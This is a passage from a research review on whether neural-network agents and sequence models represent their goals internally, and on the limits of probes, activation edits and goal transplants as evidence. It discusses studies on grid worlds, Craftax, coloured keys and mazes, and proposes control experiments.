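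To tell whether an agent has a general routine for reaching valuable objects or relies on reflexes, an experimenter could block the usual way of getting coal, so that the agent could only reach it through an unfamiliar sequence of steps. An agent with the general routine might find the new sequence, but one that relies on reflexes probably wouldn't.

The transplants also may not reveal where the original agent kept its goals, because the transplanted weights contain the results of new training. The 50 million extra steps are a twentieth of the original training, and they may have created a preference that was not there before. The penalty also favours solutions that change few weights. The author took the idea from research on language models, in which transplanting a small subset of retrained weights recovers much of the benefit of retraining. Small effective subsets may therefore be a common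 result of retraining, unrelated to goals in particular. A useful control would be to retrain the agent on something other than a new goal, such as coping with unfamiliar terrain, and see whether transferring the improvement takes just as few weights.

Whichever account is right, the transplants make fast relearning in the experiment with coloured keys more plausible. If changing 1% of the weights or less can make a Craftax agent hunt cows, switching an agent from blue keys to purple ones may also take only a small change.

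### Inferring someone else's goal

Keeping track of a goal is more useful to a network when it has to predict the behaviour of an agent whose goal it isn't given. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained sequence models on recordings of such behaviour. The models learned to predict what came next, mainly the agent's next action, from everything that had happened so far. They received no rewards and no description of the task.

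In the grid-world recordings, an agent moves around a 7 by 7 board with four walls and eight coloured cells, whose positions change every episode. Its task is to step on certain colours in a set order. The researchers treat each of four fixed pairs of colours as one *subgoal*, and each recorded task consists of three subgoals. The observations show the board and the agent's position, but not the task or which cells the agent has already visited. To predict the next move well, the model has to work out where the agent is going.

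Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current subgoal from the activations of a six-layer transformer. Accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network. With four subgoals, random guessing would score 25%. The probes also assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the model saw more of the agent's behaviour during an episode.

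Some of this accuracy could come from remembering the order of the subgoals. In the 16 training tasks the paper lists, each subgoal is followed by one of only two others, so a guess based only on the previous subgoal would be right half the time. Such guesses would be about 42% accurate overall, assuming 25% accuracy on the first subgoal, equally common tasks and three stages of equal length. An accuracy of 50% is less impressive compared with 42% than with 25%. However, the model must still combine information from different moments to keep track of the order, since the current observation doesn't show it. The average also includes the start of each episode, before there is any evidence of where the agent is going.

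### Making the model pursue a subgoal

To find out whether they could control the model through these activations, the researchers trained a small edit for each subgoal g. It changes the activations e at one layer to

e′ = e + U_g e

where U_g is a table of numbers that stays the same for as long as the subgoal does. The researchers trained only these tables, using recordings with the subgoals labelled, and left the model's own weights unchanged. They then let the model choose the actions and applied the edits one after another to take it through a new task.

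The new grid-world task had six subgoals instead of three, and none of its transitions between subgoals appeared in the training tasks. The edited model still had a high success rate. The edits worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from the middle layers almost to the output. The later layers apparently still contain the subgoal, but editing it there is too late to change the action.

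The edits were trained on labelled examples, so they may have added some of the goal-seeking behaviour, but probably not all of it. The right move depends on the positions of the agent, the walls and the coloured cells. A linear change at one layer would be unlikely to compute a route from these, so the model's own layers probably did most of the navigation. In the terms used for the maze agent, this model is retargetable between familiar subgoals, including in new orders, but the experiment did not test a subgoal that was missing from the recordings.

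The researchers also trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to discover useful edits without labels. It learned to switch edits almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoals. This match mostly disappeared when they trained the two networks together instead of training the sequence model first. They conclude that learning to predict actions had already given the sequence model an internal structure that matched the subgoals.

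They then tested the metacontroller's edits on a simulated four-legged robot. They took the internal codes that were active when the robot reached a given colour and reused them in new layouts. Injecting the code for blue 30 steps into an episode, when the robot might already be heading elsewhere, raised its success rate at reaching blue from 23% to 36%. In another test, the robot had to visit two colours in an order that never occurred in the recordings, and injecting the code for the second colour raised success from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly influence where the robot goes, but the robot still failed most of the time. The researchers note that the codes came from a noisy sampling process.

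These models represent the goal of the agent in the recordings. Hubinger and colleagues would call this modelling a goal rather than internalising one. The distinction matters less once the model chooses the actions itself, because it then acts on its estimate of what such an agent would be trying to reach.

### When does a network need to represent its goal?

Unlike the other two agents, the sequence models could make better predictions by keeping an estimate of the current subgoal in their activations. The subgoal changed several times in each recording, far too quickly for training to adjust the weights each time. The observation didn't show the subgoal, but the agent's earlier moves gave clues about it.

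In the key experiment, the rewarded colour stayed the same for a whole phase and nothing in an episode revealed it, so the agent could store it only in its weights. In Craftax, the next target changed often, but the agent could usually tell what to do from its surroundings and inventory, so it had little need to remember a target separately.

This suggests that frequently changing the goal is not enough to produce a goal representation in the activations. The agent must also be able to find out what the current goal is, and it has more reason to store the answer if it cannot look it up again at the next step. But the three studies differ in other ways that could explain the results. The sequence models learned from examples of competent behaviour, with a correct action to predict at every step, while the other agents learned from rewards.

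A modified version of the key experiment could test this explanation in an agent that learns from rewards. The experimenter would give the agent a memory that lasts from one episode to the next, let it observe its rewards, and change the rewarded colour at random every ten episodes. The agent would have to guess in the first episode of each block, for an average return of about 0.55. It could then remember the result and earn close to 1 in each of the other nine, averaging about 0.95 over the block. Without memory, it could not average much more than 0.55. An agent that reached 0.95 would have to carry the current colour in its memory, and the experimenter could try replacing blue with purple in that memory to see which key the agent collected.

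## Can probes and interventions show that a goal is represented?

Suppose an experimenter replaces "blue" with "purple" in the memory of an agent that collects coloured keys, and the agent still goes to the blue key. The memory may play no part in the choice, but the agent may also have a second copy of the colour that the experimenter missed. Probes and edits can mislead in several ways:

| Result | Tempting conclusion | Another explanation |
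|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the goal | The agent uses the goal | Nothing later in the network depends on this information |
| A probe fails to read the goal | The agent does not represent it | The code is nonlinear, or it is somewhere else |
| An edit redirects the agent | The agent normally chooses this way | The edit put the network in a state it never enters by itself |
| An edit has no effect | The agent does not use the information | Other copies of the goal remained |

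Several of these problems affect the study in which Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate text grids. OpenAI trained this model as a general-purpose language model, without goal randomisation, and its prompt states the goal's position. The study therefore helps to assess the methods, but not the effect of randomising an agent's goals.

### Information the agent ignores

A powerful probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Researchers measure this with a *control task*, an idea from 2019 that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. They replace the real labels with random ones and train the probe again. The probe's *selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

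selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

On the five-by-five board, the experimenter could give each of the 600 pairs of agent cell and goal cell a random label and keep it the same in every episode. If a probe predicts the goal correctly 95% of the time and the random label 90% of the time, its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 5 points. Most of its accuracy on the goal could come from memorising.

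Even a highly selective probe may read information that the network doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but changing those activations did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count there. An experimenter who edited only the layers where the count was easiest to read would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use that information.

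*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that, in one model, one probe scored near its maximum at every layer, while edits had their largest effect at layer 5.

The direction that a probe finds within a layer can also be misleading. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into simpler features and compared them with a probe for true and false statements. Switching off the features closest to the probe's direction rarely changed the model's behaviour. The behaviour changed nearly three times as often, in 17.6% of cases, when the features to switch off were chosen partly by how active they were.

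### Goals that a probe misses

A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the place tested. The Craftax agent's activations predicted its next achievement no better than the observation did, but this too is weak evidence that they contain no further information about it.

For example, two units could take the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the goal is to the left, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is to the right. No linear probe can classify more than three of these four pairs correctly, but a later layer can classify all four by computing whether the two values add up to zero.

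In the grid study, the neural network probe outperformed the linear one, about 70% to 39%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model's map is nonlinear. The 39% seems to be the linear probe's best result, since the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues shows a range from 20% to 39% across grid sizes.

However, the design of the test put the linear probe at a disadvantage. Each probe received the activations h together with the coordinates x and y of one cell, and had to name what was in that cell. A linear probe gives each possible answer c the score

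w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

where w_c, u_c, v_c and b_c are the numbers that training adjusts. The activations enter only through w_c · h, which is the same for every cell of a grid. When the goal moves, h changes, but the score for "goal" rises or falls by the same amount everywhere. The probe therefore cannot label cell A as the goal and cell B as open on one grid, and then swap the two labels on another. It would fail at this even if the activations contained the goal's row and column as two plain numbers.

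A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone. The researchers did something similar for the distance to the goal, and the linear probe did almost as well as the neural network. Before the model began to reason, the linear probe was off by 3.4 steps on average and the neural network by 3.2.

A similar experiment also suggests caution. Researchers trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello and first read the board from its activations with a nonlinear probe. Others later showed that a linear probe could read it when they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its colour.

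The map that the neural network probe recovered is also imprecise. According to the poster, only 30% of the cells that the probe labelled as the goal were correct on 7 by 7 grids, and 7% on 15 by 15 grids. Since each grid has one goal, the probe marked about a dozen cells as the goal on each 15 by 15 grid.

To see whether the model acts on this map, Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the best moves on the decoded grid. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded grid, compared with about 87% on the true grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were right for the decoded one. The researchers take this as a sign that many mistakes come from wrong beliefs about the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. But on an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards any given goal, so a wrong move will often suit a wrong map by chance.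 Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how often this happens.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

If editing a network's activations changes its behaviour, the edited activations can affect behaviour. To conclude that the network normally works this way, we also have to assume that it could have reached the edited state without the edit. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common kinds of edit often push activations outside their natural range (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

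This can be harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the part that changed. But an edit can also activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network in which four activations feed three units. The network chooses class A if the units add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the difference between the two classes' average activations. Mini and colleagues made their cheese vector by a similar subtraction.

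| Input | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

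The edit succeeds in both cases. In the first, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. In the second, it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural A. Someone who looked only at the network's decisions could not tell the two cases apart.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this problem in language models. They planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all the test sentences, so the models behaved as before. They then made about 1.4 million edits meant to change a model's choice of word, for instance from "he" to "she". They switched the pathways off to see which successful edits depended on them.

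On the he-or-she task, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded properly. An edit can therefore look normal where the experimenter makes it and still have abnormal effects in later layers. Edits found by an automated search were especially unreliable. With planted pathways that drive individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of these edits' successes on this task came mainly through the pathways. Kobayashi and colleagues also used training to find their edits for each subgoal, so it would be worth running the same check on those edits.

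Hidden pathways seem to be less of a problem in models that nobody has tampered with. At most 0.8% of successful standard edits in these models relied heavily on individual later units being outside their normal range. But hidden pathways could be more common than this suggests, because the test missed nearly all the planted pathways in which each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. For agents with goals, hidden pathways are most concerning when the edit itself is extreme, as most of the successful single-channel edits in Heist were.

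### Edits that fail because other copies remain

A network may also keep working after an edit because other parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models. When the researchers switched off some attention heads, which move information between tokens, other heads became more important. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that removing a component can therefore make it seem less important than it is.

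Remaining copies of the information may explain why none of the 456 single-layer patches in the grid study changed the model's move. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of either the goal or the agent. They chose pairs in which no move was optimal on both grids, and in which the unpatched model chose an optimal move on each. They patched activations at four places: the whole text of the grid, the changed cells only, and the formatting text just before and just after the model's reasoning.

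The single-layer patches covered only layers 7, 15 and 23 of the model's 24 layers. At layer 23, almost no computation remains to carry a change from the grid text to the action. At the earlier two layers, the tokens after the grid already contain information about it, which a patch to the grid leaves in place. The model also writes out its reasoning before it moves, and the researchers note that it has usually chosen a move by the end of it. If this reasoning stays the same during the patch, the model can read its original choice there.

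According to the paper's appendix, patching all layers at once always changed the move, but according to the main text, it did so only at certain tokens. Either way, the patched activations carry enough information to change the move, though the network's design almost guarantees this. The model computes its move from the activations at the last token, so replacing all of them with those from another run reproduces that run's move. The patch could be transferring the goal's location or direction, or just the move itself.

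As a control, the researchers patched between situations with the same best move, and the model kept its move in all 144 cases. This is good evidence that patching does not simply make the model act at random, but it does not show that the patch carries a goal, because a patch that carried only the instruction "up" would also leave "up" unchanged. A more informative test would keep the same goal patched in while the model takes several steps. If the patch carries the goal, the model should turn at the right places, but if it carries a single move, the model should keep going in one direction.

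### Is the goal inside the agent?

All these tests assume that the agent contains a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question this assumption and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

One argument is that the environment partly determines what an agent's goal is. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it is only aware of searching for something yellow. An astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. If this argument is right, even a complete description of an agent's internals might not tell us what its goal is. The maze agent is a good example, because its cheese channels may simply respond to yellow.

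It is also unclear how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. The same difficulty arises with Arghal and colleagues' language model. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts. When a maze had two equally short paths to the goal and the key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. We could say that its goal was to reach the goal square and that the key distracted it, or that it also had a weaker goal of collecting keys.

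Rajcic and Søgaard's other main argument is that many different mechanisms can make an agent pursue the same goal. On the five-by-five board, for instance, a lookup table, a list of displacements and the sign rule can all take an agent to the goal. A probe for "pursuing this goal" might therefore have no common feature to detect. To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each one had learned, and it did no better than chance.

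The paper also cites a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task instead of a particular goal. The Heist agent's activations may also track progress, since they change as it collects each item.

The best reply is to claim only that, in one particular network, a pattern varies with the goal, later layers use it to choose actions, and editing it changes where the agent goes. Experiments could disprove this claim. Other networks need not use the same pattern, because a researcher can train a new probe for each one. Similarly, a programmer can find and change the player's score in two computer games that store it at different places in memory.

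Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment does not count against this narrower claim, because it compared the weights of separately trained networks. A probe for the current goal compares the activations of a single network whose weights stay the same. A single network could still use several mechanisms for the same goal, for example in different parts of a maze. Editing one mechanism would then work in some places and fail in others, as happened with one of the maze agent's cheese channels.

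Editing a pattern can show that it controls where the mouse goes, but not whether it stands for cheese or for yellow things. Tests in environments with other yellow objects would rule out some descriptions but never all of them. Finding that a system uses a goal variable that can be edited also doesn't show that the system is an agent with aims of its own, since a thermostat's temperature setting is such a variable.

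Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings, so they might not object to the narrower claim. Their paper seems to have no published reply. Arghal and colleagues cite the paper, but only for the limits of judging goals from behaviour.

### Controls for a convincing study

Suppose a researcher believes that an agent's activations contain the row and column of its goal on a five-by-five board whose walls change every episode. To show that training produced this information in a usable form, the researcher would first have to train the same probe on the raw input, on the agent's position alone and on the activations of an untrained network with the same design, then compare the results. Arghal and colleagues report no such comparisons for their map probes. To show that goal randomisation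 in particular was responsible, the researcher would also need to compare the agent with one trained on a fixed goal.

Edits should keep the network's activations within their normal range. The simplest way is to copy activations from a real episode with the desired goal, but mixing parts of two normal states can still produce an abnormal one, so the researcher should check the later layers as well as the place of the edit. It is useful to compare the edit with patches from episodes with the same goal and with random changes of the same size. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far an edit moves activations from their natural range and repeating the edit in different contexts, because one that seems harmless in one situation can change behaviour in another.

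Held-out goals test whether the pattern follows a general rule. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, calls a property *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it from new examples similar to its training data. It calls the property *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, still works when the researcher changes the input in ways that alter the property. Even strong decodability does not show that the model uses the property, so the paper tests steering separately.

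On the board, the researcher could train the probe with 20 of the cells as goals and test it on the other five. Success would show that the code for rows and columns extends to goal cells that weren't in the probe's training data. If the agent had also never trained on those five goals, the researcher could write one of them into the activations and start the agent from many cells. An agent that uses the pattern as its goal should reach that cell whatever walls are in the way, while a patch that carried only a move or a fixed route would fail in most layouts.
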